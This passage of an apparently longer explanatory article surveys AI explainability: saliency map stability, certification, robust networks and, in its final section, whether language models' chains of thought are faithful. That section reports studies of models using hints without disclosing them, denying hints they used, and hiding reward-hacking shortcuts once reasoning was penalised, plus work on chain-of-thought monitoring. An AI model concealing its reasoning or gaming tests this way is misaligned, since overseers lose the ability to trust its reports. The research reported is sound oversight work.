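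Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone using the model to learn about the world, such as which signs in a scan indicate a disease, should want only the influences that persist from case to case. A refused applicant seems closer to the person debugging, since she wants to know what happened to her application.

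### What smoothing costs

Averaging is a common remedy for unstable explanations. SmoothGrad, the best-known example, adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their gradient maps. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved an upper limit on the instability of SmoothGrad and of a variant of LIME. Doubling the spread of the noise halves this limit.

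Averaging can also make an explanation wrong. Suppose the bank averages each applicant's SHAP values over all incomes within 2 of the real one. The applicant who earns 34.9 now gets about −0.334 for income and −0.479 for debt, and the one who earns 35.1 gets −0.316 and −0.471. The ratio falls from 1.1 to about 0.1. But the first applicant received the whole penalty of 0.3 and her explanation includes only about half of it, while the second received no penalty and his explanation includes nearly half.

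Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that this trade-off can arise with any model, and prove that it exists for SmoothGrad. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, seem to disagree. They found that moderate smoothing usually made explanations both more stable and more faithful, though they accept that the most stable explanation is an empty one that never changes, as if the bank sent every refused customer the same letter.

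The disagreement comes largely from two ways of measuring faithfulness. Tan and Tian's measure, according to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), amounts under common settings to asking whether the explanation matches the model's gradient. Yeh and colleagues ask how well it predicts the effect of sizeable changes. They use the expected value of

(**I** · *e*(*x*) − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − **I**)])²

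where *f* is the model and **I** is a random change to the input.

For the applicant who earns 34.9, the gradient for income is 0.05 per thousand. The average rise in score between incomes of 32.9 and 36.9 is 0.125 per thousand, because that range includes the jump. The average is wrong as a description of the slope at 34.9, but it is a better guide to what happens if her income changes by 2. Her score would rise by 0.4 if her income rose by 2, and fall by 0.1 if it fell by 2. The gradient predicts a change of 0.1 either way, which is correct for the fall but off by 0.3 for the rise. The average predicts 0.25 either way and is off by 0.15 both times, which halves the mean squared error. So smoothing can improve predictions about larger changes, up to a point, but it makes the explanation of this particular case less exact.

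An explanation can also change when a model is retrained on different data. In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained networks on two separate parts of an image collection and compared their saliency maps for the same picture. Smoothing made the two maps more alike, but less like the original gradient maps. Their upper bound on the loss of fidelity grows in proportion to the noise added for smoothing. They recommend favouring fidelity for debugging and stability for scientific discovery, much as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do.

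### What a certificate guarantees

Smoothing can do more than calm an explanation down. It can also supply a mathematical guarantee, by a technique called randomized smoothing. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, produced the first guarantees for individual pixels, in three steps:

1. Mark the top *K* per cent of pixels in a saliency map as important and the rest as unimportant.
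2. Add random noise to the image 100 times and repeat the marking each time.
3. Certify a pixel if the results show, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that it gets the same mark more than 75 per cent of the time. Otherwise, abstain.

A certified pixel keeps its mark under *every* change to the image up to a certain size, including changes that someone chose on purpose. That size is

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

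where σ is the spread of the noise, τ is the 75 per cent threshold and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15, *R* is about 0.10.

This radius is small. It limits the combined length of the changes to all pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the random changes in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment would have a length of about 12 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, more than a hundred times the certified radius. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed map, not the original one, and it means only that a pixel's mark will stay the same, not that the mark correctly shows whether the pixel influenced the model.

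Experiments with 12 explanation methods and five image models show that an explanation can be certifiable without pointing to the right part of an image. Anani and colleagues arranged four pictures in a square and checked whether the certified pixels fell in the picture that the explanation was about. On one network, gradient maps computed at the final layer were among the most certifiable, but they located the right picture no better than chance. These maps were an almost constant grid pattern. Deleting the pixels they marked still made the network's confidence drop steeply, which would normally count as evidence of faithfulness. Anani and colleagues suspect that the grid-shaped holes themselves disrupted the network.

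Two methods did well on all the tests. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, and layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network to the pixels. For most other methods that work backwards through the network, almost no pixels could be certified at the input layer.

### Sanity checks

An explanation can pass a stability test by never changing, so evaluators also need to check that it changes when it should. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, which destroyed what the network had learned. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a network could only memorise them, and compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained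 on the correct labels. If a method highlights the same parts of a CT scan when the network has been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Plain gradient maps passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which draws on the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained model.

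The result for integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image, was less clear. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, so a person looking at the picture could easily have taken it for a good explanation. But the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative lost all resemblance to the original almost immediately.

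Researchers still use these tests, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did for a new image model. The tests can expose bad methods, but passing them doesn't show that a method works. Software that printed a scrambled list of the network's weights would pass because its output would differ for every network, but it would explain nothing.

### Does agreement between methods help?

Another way to check an explanation is to compute it with a second method. Different methods often give different results. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) cites studies that found SHAP and LIME rarely give the same answer.

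Two explanation methods can disagree and both be right if they answer different questions. For the applicant who earns 30 and owes 12, for example, SHAP assigns more of the shortfall to income than to debt, while the gradient shows that a thousand euros of debt matters twice as much as a thousand euros of income. Schuster and Boge therefore compare only methods with the same goal. They propose that such methods should give the same explanation for the same model or decision, and different explanations for different ones. Before it is compared with others, each method must also, on its own, give similar explanations for similar cases and distinct ones for distinct cases.

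The idea comes from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If methods with different weaknesses agree, the agreement is unlikely to be an artefact. But methods may share a weakness. In the loan model, for example, three methods could estimate how far each input moved this applicant's score from the reference: the gradient times the difference in inputs, LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood (its slopes multiplied by the same difference), and integrated gradients. All three give −0.5 for income and −0.4 for debt. These answers are stable, vary between applicants, and would change if the bank changed its weights. But they are wrong. They add up to −0.9 when the true gap is −1.2, because all three methods rely on slopes, which don't capture a sudden penalty.

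Adding SHAP to the comparison would reveal the problem. So would adding a second model that is identical except that it lacks the penalty. The three methods would explain both models in the same way, which violates the requirement that different models get different explanations. The criterion therefore works if someone happens to include the right method or model, but that is hard to ensure without already suspecting the penalty.

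A correct explanation can also fail the criterion. In a purely linear model, the gradient is rightly the same for everyone, but the criterion requires distinct explanations for distinct cases. Schuster and Boge allow for exceptions that are known in advance, but identifying these again requires some knowledge of the model.

They acknowledge that agreement doesn't ensure correctness, and their paper reports no experiments. Failing the criterion is a good reason to distrust an explanation, but it's still unknown how much passing should increase our trust. They suggest finding out on test problems where the correct explanation is known.

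### Who gains from ambiguity

Disagreement between explanation methods helps a bank in a dispute with a customer. Bordt and colleagues (2022), cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, argue that post hoc explanations are not effective in adversarial contexts, partly because they are ambiguous and cannot supply a unique, truthful reason for a decision. The bank chooses the method, the reference and the settings, and several choices may be defensible, so it can pick the explanation that suits it best without stating anything false. The customer sees only one letter and has no model on which to try the alternatives. Explanations can also be designed to mislead.

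The bank would lose some of this advantage if it had to fix its method, reference and settings before seeing any individual case, and if someone independent could query the model and compute other explanations. The letter would still give one of several possible explanations, but the bank could no longer choose it to fit the dispute.

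## Are robust models easier to explain?

Explanations of image classifiers are unstable largely because the networks themselves are, so a network that resists small changes to its input should be easier to explain. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on networks that resist adversarial examples. They have found that explanations improve, but more in how they look than in how faithful they are to the network.

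### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Searching for a counterfactual explanation and searching for an adversarial example can lead to the same point. Without the penalty term, the loan model's score is −1 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt, so an applicant who earns 30 and owes 12 (in thousands of euros) gets −0.7. The gradient, (0.05, −0.10), has length √(0.05² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.112. A step of length 1 can therefore raise the score by at most 0.112, which happens only when the step follows the gradient. The nearest approved application, still an income of about 32.8 and a debt of 6.4, is 0.7 / 0.112 ≈ 6.26 away.

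This point gives an honest applicant a counterfactual explanation, but it also shows a dishonest one the smallest lie that would get the loan. DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, takes steps of −*f*(*x*)∇*f*(*x*) / ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖², where *f* is the score and ∇*f* its gradient. Here the step is (2.8, −5.6), which leads to the same point. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) writes both searches as a single minimisation, with the same trade-off Wachter and colleagues use between a small change to the input and an output close to the target.

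Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared counterfactual explanation methods with adversarial attacks. They showed that, for a linear score and suitable settings, the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues gives the same answer as the attack DeepFool. They also ran both kinds of method on data about incomes and criminal defendants, ranked the inputs by how much each method changed them, and compared the rankings. When the counterfactual method and the attack both followed the gradient, or both used a generative model to keep the altered case realistic, the rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 (1 is complete agreement). When one followed the gradient and the other used a generative model, it fell as low as 0.63. The tests let every input change, so a bank that only suggests changes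 people can make would probably see less agreement. Even so, Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models.

If the searches are the same, something else must distinguish an explanation from an attack. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent and think the difference lies in meaning. "Debt" means something to a person, while the brightness of a single pixel does not. Freiesleben disagrees, and argues that an adversarial example must by definition be misclassified. A classifier that never made mistakes would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, because some picture of a 9 would be the closest one to a given 3. In Freiesleben's lending example, telling an applicant that a higher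 salary and one fewer loan would have led to approval explains the refusal, whereas an applicant who gets the loan by falsely claiming to have two pets has attacked the model.

This seems right, although in lending the distinction can depend on facts outside the model. An applicant who clears her debt with an unrecorded loan from her brother misleads the bank, but she submits the same file as an applicant who pays it off with her own money.

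Freiesleben also names a less important difference, which is that a counterfactual must be the closest case with a different result, while an attack only has to change the result. In the full loan model, which includes the penalty, the applicant scores −1.0. DeepFool's first step is (4, −8), which takes her to an income of 34 and a debt of 4. The step also removes the penalty, an effect the gradient did not reflect, so her score rises to 0.3, well past the approval line. The attack succeeds but makes poor advice, because it involves 43 per cent more change than she needs.

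A search for the nearest image with a different label usually finds one that the network has mislabeled. Freiesleben's explanation is that pictures of different things are far apart, and most inputs between them are unlike anything in the training data, so the network handles them unreliably. If a network had no such errors nearby, an attacker would have to change the picture visibly to change its label, and the attack would start to look like an explanation.

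### Why robust networks have clearer gradients

Adversarial training is the usual way to remove these errors. It chooses the network's weights θ to minimise the average, over all training images *x* with correct labels *y*, of

max loss(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*), taken over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In practice, the software searches for a change to an image, of at most ε, that makes the network as wrong as possible, and then adjusts the weights to correct the network's output for the altered image.

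*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported an unexpected benefit of this training. The trained networks' gradients followed visible features such as edges, whereas ordinary networks had needed sophisticated extra techniques to produce anything recognisable. Other kinds of robust training have the same effect. When software repeatedly changes an image's pixels to raise a network's score for some class, the result is generally a grainy version of the original if the network is ordinary, but looks like a member of the class if the network was adversarially trained. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same result with randomized smoothing, applied to a classifier's outputs instead of its explanations.

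For a linear model, the link follows from geometry. If the score is *w* · *x* with no constant term, the gradient is *w*, and the distance from *x* to the decision boundary is |*w* · *x*| / ‖*w*‖. This equals the length of *x* times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between *x* and *w*. So among images of equal length, those farthest from the boundary most resemble the gradient map or its negative. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that the connection holds strictly only for linear models and weakens as a neural network becomes less linear.

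*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a more general explanation. Real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels, and researchers call this part the data manifold. Ordinary training teaches a network to classify real photographs correctly, but it hardly controls how the network's score changes when an image is altered in ways that make it less like a real photograph.

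The loan model can have the same problem. Suppose the bank records income in two fields that always agree, and uses the formula

score = −1 + 5.05 × income₁ − 5.00 × income₂ − 0.10 × debt

Every real customer gets the same score as before. But judging by the gradient, the first income field counts heavily in a customer's favour and the second heavily against, which is absurd. The model is also fragile, since a typing error of €140 in the first field would get this applicant her loan. A small penalty on the length of the gradient would push both income weights to about 0.025, because the gradient is shortest when the 0.05 they add up to is split equally. The model would be about as accurate as before, far more robust, and much easier to explain.

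Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training does something similar to image networks. It discourages sensitivity in every direction, but the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell classes apart, so training first removes sensitivity to changes that lead off the manifold. They prove that, for very small noise, relative robustness to these off-manifold changes is equivalent to the gradient lying along the manifold. Their experiments support the claim that robust training produces this kind of robustness, but they have not proved that it must.

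Their account also suggests that a network can be too robust. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they trained networks with increasing robustness and compared their gradients with an image generator's gradients, which point towards more typical pictures. The resemblance peaked at an intermediate level of robustness. Beyond that level, the networks stopped responding to real differences between photographs, and both accuracy and resemblance fell.

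Researchers still make practical use of these gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), a paper on image generation, trains its guiding classifier adversarially. The paper cites earlier work that arbitrarily changed the gradients of ordinary classifiers without affecting their accuracy.

### 1-Lipschitz networks and their certificates

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee anything, because an attack that the network never met in training may still succeed. A 1-Lipschitz network does offer a guarantee. Its score can never change by more than its input does:

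|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*z*)| ≤ ‖*x* − *z*‖ for all inputs *x* and *z*

The simplest way to build such a network is to impose this limit on every layer. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either.

Suppose such a network sorts images into two classes by the sign of the score, and one image scores 3. To change its label, an attacker has to bring the score down to 0, which means changing the image by at least 3. The size of the score is therefore a certified safe radius, though the true distance to the other class may be longer. In the loan example, the two are equal. Dividing the loan score (without the penalty) by 0.112 gives a 1-Lipschitz model in which the applicant scores −6.26, and her distance from approval is exactly 6.26.

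Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained networks of this kind with a library from the DEEL research project. Their training loss comes from optimal transport, the problem of pairing two sets of points so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. For classes A (*y* = 1) and B (*y* = −1), the loss is

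average *f* over B − average *f* over A + λ × average of max(0, *m* − *y f*(*x*))

Minimising the difference between the averages pushes the scores of the two classes as far apart as the limit allows. The final term penalises images that do not score at least *m* on the correct side. Serrurier and colleagues proved that in a network that minimises this loss perfectly, the gradient at an image lies along the line to its partner in the other class. If the classes are also clearly separated, moving a distance of |*f*(*x*)| along that line reaches the nearest point on the boundary. The smallest attack is then also a step towards a real member of the other class, which makes it a reasonable counterfactual. In one demonstration, following the gradient further turned a handwritten 0 into a 5.

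Real networks only approximate the perfect one, so the proof needs support from experiments. Serrurier and colleagues measured faithfulness as the correlation between the importance a map gives to a set of pixels and the drop in score when noise replaces them. They measured instability as 1 minus the rank correlation between explanations of nearby images. For plain gradient maps, they found:

| | 1-Lipschitz network | Ordinary network |
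|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.240 | 0.004 |
| Faithfulness, cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Instability, ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Instability, cats and dogs | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 67% | 75% |
| Accuracy, cats and dogs | 96% | 98% |

The 1-Lipschitz network does better on every measure of explanation, but from a low base. A correlation of 0.24 is weak, and an instability of 0.60 means the explanation maps of two nearby images have a rank correlation of only 0.40. The improvement also depends on the explanation method. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad's faithfulness was about zero for both networks, and Grad-CAM did slightly worse on the 1-Lipschitz one.

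More impressively, Serrurier and colleagues found that the 1-Lipschitz network's maps agreed with human judgements better than the maps of more than 100 other networks, including one trained specifically to agree with people. The judgements came from a dataset in which people had marked the parts of ImageNet pictures that mattered for recognising them. However, the network's counterfactuals were less clear for ImageNet pictures than for simpler images. Training also took three to six times as long, and doubling the network's size raised its accuracy only to 70 per cent.

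A known limit on steepness can also make some kinds of explanation more useful to the person who receives them. Günther and colleagues proved that such a limit is not enough to make a gradient informative about other cases, because even a gentle slope can change direction within a tiny distance. The limit does make a counterfactual informative about other cases if the bank also reports the counterfactual's score. In the loan model without the penalty, an applicant with an income of 46 and a debt of 12 scores 0.1. The score changes by at most 0.112 per unit of distance, so everyone within 0.1 / 0.112 = 0.89 of that point also gets a loan. An applicant who knew the limit could safely aim for anywhere in that circle instead of a single point.

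### Training on explanations to gain robustness

Robust networks seem to have more readable gradients, and training a network to have readable gradients also seems to make it more robust. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) introduced a training objective that directly rewards gradients that match human perception. The resulting networks resisted attacks significantly better than ordinary ones, and better alignment brought more robustness.

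Two papers from 2026 combine explanations with adversarial training, which makes it harder to tell what the explanations contribute. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add several terms to the usual classification loss. One penalises the network if a small attack changes its output or its Grad-CAM map. Another, the guidance term, rewards Grad-CAM maps that match a picture of the regions the network should use. They use a greyscale copy of the image as this picture to avoid paying people to draw one, assuming that contrast and brightness often show where the objects are. This would fail for a black dog in front of a white wall, because the background is brighter than the object. Further terms encourage short explanations and sensible behaviour on blends of two images.

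The method was tested on eight image sets, with attacks that changed each pixel by at most 2 per cent of its range. On Caltech101, the network classified 98.23 per cent of attacked images correctly, compared with 77.43 per cent for the best rival method and 38.51 per cent for ordinary training. On LabelMe, a harder set, it classified 55.66 per cent correctly, while no rival reached 10 per cent. Training took about 16 per cent longer.

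However, the guidance term seems to contribute little to these results. When Chen and colleagues removed it, accuracy under attack stayed the same or rose on six of the eight datasets. When they removed the adversarial term instead, accuracy on LabelMe fell to 11.32 per cent. They conclude that guidance mainly improves the explanations, but their results on this are mixed. One test deletes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the network's confidence falls. On this test, guidance improved the explanations on four datasets and made them worse on the other four. Another test keeps only the highlighted pixels and checks whether they are enough for the prediction. The network without guidance did better on this test on six datasets. That network was still penalised for changes in its Grad-CAM maps, so stable explanations may have contributed to its robustness.

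Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME to find suspicious parts of an image. Their software flags a part if the network's score is too sensitive to it, if LIME gives it a lot of weight but a more trusted network does not, or if its LIME weight varies too much between similar images. It then masks the flagged parts, penalises the network's sensitivity to them, trains on adversarial examples, and repeats the process. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a multi-step attack from 44.06 to 71.41 per cent. But adversarial training alone would also have raised it, and Wang and colleagues report no figures for a network trained that way, so their result can't establish that the explanations helped.

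### Clear pictures and faithful ones

Most of the evidence that robust models have clearer gradients concerns how the gradients look. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that interpretability methods for images commonly aim to produce pictures that people can inspect. But guided backpropagation produced crisp outlines even for a network with random weights, so a map that follows edges may reveal nothing about the network. The deletion tests by Serrurier and colleagues are better evidence because they measure how the model's score changes when parts of the input are removed.

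If an ordinary network responds to scattered pixels, a noisy saliency map describes it accurately. Robust training produces clearer maps by changing the network, so a hospital cannot use a robust network's maps to explain diagnoses made by an ordinary one.

This also offers a way around the trade-off between stable and faithful explanations. Srinivas and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad maps are the gradients of a smoothed model, so they are exact for that model and only approximate for the original. The same holds for the loan applicant who earns 34.9 and owes 12. When the bank averaged her SHAP values over incomes within 2 of hers, it got −0.334 for income and −0.479 for debt, which did not match her score. If the bank averaged her score in the same way, the score would be about −0.613, and the two SHAP values would add up exactly to the difference between it and the reference applicant's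 score of 0.2. The explanation would then be both stable and faithful. However, the lending rule would change, and someone who earns slightly more than 35 would bear part of a penalty that previously did not apply.

Even a clear and faithful map may show that a network relies on the wrong thing. Srinivas and colleagues define signal as any part of an image that carries information about the label. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, grass is signal by this definition, and a robust network may highlight it clearly. Such a map would be useful to a developer, but a user might take its clarity as a sign that the network had good reasons.

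It is also unclear how far the link extends beyond images. A loan file has no appearance for a gradient to resemble, although the example with two income fields suggests that robustness can make explanations of tabular models more sensible too. For language models, researchers would first have to restate the question, because an attacker cannot change a word slightly, as they can a pixel, and has to replace it, which may change the meaning of the sentence.

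### Small attacks and new conditions

A network can resist small attacks and still fail on ordinary images from a different collection. The network that Chen and colleagues trained on Caltech101 withstood nearly all attacks on Caltech101 images, but it classified only 38 to 47 per cent of unaltered pictures of the same kinds of object from the other three collections correctly. An ordinary network got 28 to 48 per cent right. The robust network did better on two of the collections and slightly worse on the third. Adversarial training prepares a network for tiny changes to familiar images, but a distribution shift may change the cameras, backgrounds and angles all at once.

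Wang and colleagues also tested their network on images with added noise, blur or weather effects, and also attacked those images. Under the multi-step attack, its accuracy averaged 84.81 per cent but was only 34.31 per cent in fog. The average is oddly high, since the same kind of attack on clean images reduced accuracy to 71.41 per cent. The networks in this test may have been trained on corrupted images, in which case the result is weak evidence of how they would perform in unfamiliar conditions.

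Better guidance may help more with distribution shift than with attacks. When Chen and colleagues replaced the greyscale copies with pictures in which people had marked the relevant regions, accuracy rose from 46.59 to 56.80 per cent on one of the three unfamiliar collections and from 39.04 to 45.44 per cent on another. When they added heavy noise to the greyscale copies, accuracy fell on all three. Explanations can make a network more reliable in new conditions, but much of the benefit seems to come from people knowing which regions are relevant.

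## Do the explanations that language models give of themselves reflect how they work?

A loan score is a single number, so feature attribution can divide it among the inputs. A language model's answer may be hundreds of words long, and the model generates each word from the request and everything it has written so far. For a 500-word answer to a 2,000-word request, full attribution would produce more than 1.1 million numbers, many of them about trivial choices such as "the" after "of". Adding them up gives each input word's influence on the exact wording of the answer, although a paraphrase would have suited the reader just as well. Attributions might also show that "self-employed" strongly influenced an answer about a loan, but not what the model inferred from it.

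Users therefore get explanations in words. They can ask a model for its reasons after it answers. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users may see all of it or a summary. Assistants that search the web cite sources. These explanations are easy to read and usually plausible, but that is not evidence that they are faithful to how the model produced its answer.

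A deployer may see little more of a model's reasoning than its customers do. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, each reasoning step of a Gemini model always comes with an encrypted record and can also include a summary. A bank that builds a customer assistant on Gemini can therefore read at most a summary, which may omit an important part of the reasoning.

The assistant and the bank's scoring model are separate systems. Unless the bank gives the assistant the applicant's file and the score's attributions, its explanation of the model's refusal is a guess based on why banks usually refuse people.

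### The hint test

Researchers test whether a chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer by adding something to the prompt that is likely to influence the answer, then checking whether the model mentions it. They use this indirect test because nobody can read the process from the model's weights and compare it with the chain of thought. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the reasoning would mention it.

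In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that language models' explanations can leave out what influenced their answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration for modern language models. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on questions with biasing cues. Some questions followed a series of examples whose correct answer was always (A), and others came with a remark that the user favoured a certain answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations of biased answers and found only one that mentioned the cue.

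The other explanations gave different reasons. In one example, the model had to judge whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, it wrote that Rooney is a footballer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. With a bias towards "implausible", it wrote that the phrase was uncommon in football and probably came from American football or golf.

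Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. One hint stated that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. Another stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, and named an answer as correct. On average across all types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. For the unauthorised-access hint, the figures were 41 and 19 per cent respectively.

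These figures include a correction for chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run and some switches would have happened anyway. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer, *q* the share on which it switches to some other answer, and *n* the number of options. If random switches are spread evenly, a share *q* / (*n* − 2) of the questions should end up at the hinted answer by luck. Anthropic's researchers therefore divided the rate of mentions by

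1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2) × *p*)

Suppose a model is given hints on 1,000 four-option questions, and it switches to the hinted answer 300 times and to one of the two remaining options 60 times. Those 60 switches average 30 per option, so about 30 of the 300 switches to the hinted answer can be attributed to chance. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 68 of the 300 cases, the raw rate of mention is 23 per cent and the corrected rate is 68 / 270, or 25 per cent.

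Anthropic also tried rewarding a model for correct answers on hard problems, hoping that it would rely more on its written reasoning. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

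A user who asks a model directly may not get the truth either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes cases in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but still used the question's hint in their answers.

### What does leaving out a hint prove?

Some researchers think the hint test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because all short explanations leave something out and an omission does not necessarily make an explanation false.

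This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a fabrication, but it doesn't explain all of the results. The sentence about American football was a bad argument that appeared only when the bias was present. Lack of space doesn't seem to be the main reason for omissions either, since Anthropic found that chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. Some omissions also matter a great deal, because if the hint were an applicant's foreign surname, a letter that left it out would be useless to her even if the rest were accurate.

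A second objection is that the test covers only easy cases, in which the hint supplies the answer and the model hardly needs to reason. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work from 2025 by Scott Emmons and colleagues, among others, which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. For example, a model that has to write out twenty steps of a calculation can't easily reach the answer without showing them.

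Researchers test whether a model needs its written reasoning by altering the text. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same after most of the reasoning is removed, the model largely didn't need that reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts errors and checks whether the model carries them forward. It finds that the role of the reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. Some models also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* calls this "performative" reasoning.

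Studies disagree about whether larger models rely more on their written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models mostly relied on it less, while *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their steps more, whatever training they receive afterwards. The models in the two studies are three years apart, and the results depend on the tasks. A small model may need to write out a sum that a large one can do without writing, but both may need to write out a harder problem.

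A chain of thought can mislead a reader even when the model needs it to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) defined several levels of necessity and altered the reasoning of four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. At three of these levels, it found cases where a reader could not work out from the text what the model was doing. For example, a chain of thought might contain an intermediate figure that the model needs but give a false account of where the figure came from.

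The information missing from the text may still be present inside the model. Researchers can look for it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin on predicting whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as a second language model that read the entire chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate than the second model.

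### Penalties on written reasoning

Training can make a chain of thought less faithful. Suppose training penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The model can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut, or by taking it without mentioning it.

Google reported an accident of this kind in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the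 model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so its reasoning had become less reliable but not worthless. Google gives this episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write while reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026).

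Training can also make a model's chain of thought more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats the chain of thought as text that a model learns to write because it helps produce the output, so its contents depend on what training rewards. The paper's method encourages the model to keep as much information about the output in this text as possible. This substantially restored the usefulness of reasoning that earlier training had compressed or that pressure from a monitor had distorted. In models without such damage, it helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. Rewarding informative text could teach the model to control what its reasoning reveals, and avoiding this is one of the paper's aims.

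### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

In 2025 a large group of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere described reading chains of thought as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). Their paper concerned overseers who want to catch misbehaviour, which is less demanding than fully explaining a model because the text only needs to contain a clue. The evidence that chains of thought can serve this purpose is fairly good. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning outperformed those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning usually revealed more.

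The opportunity does seem to be shrinking. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two warning signs. One is how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and the other is how well it can control what its reasoning shows. The first is connected with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

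perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

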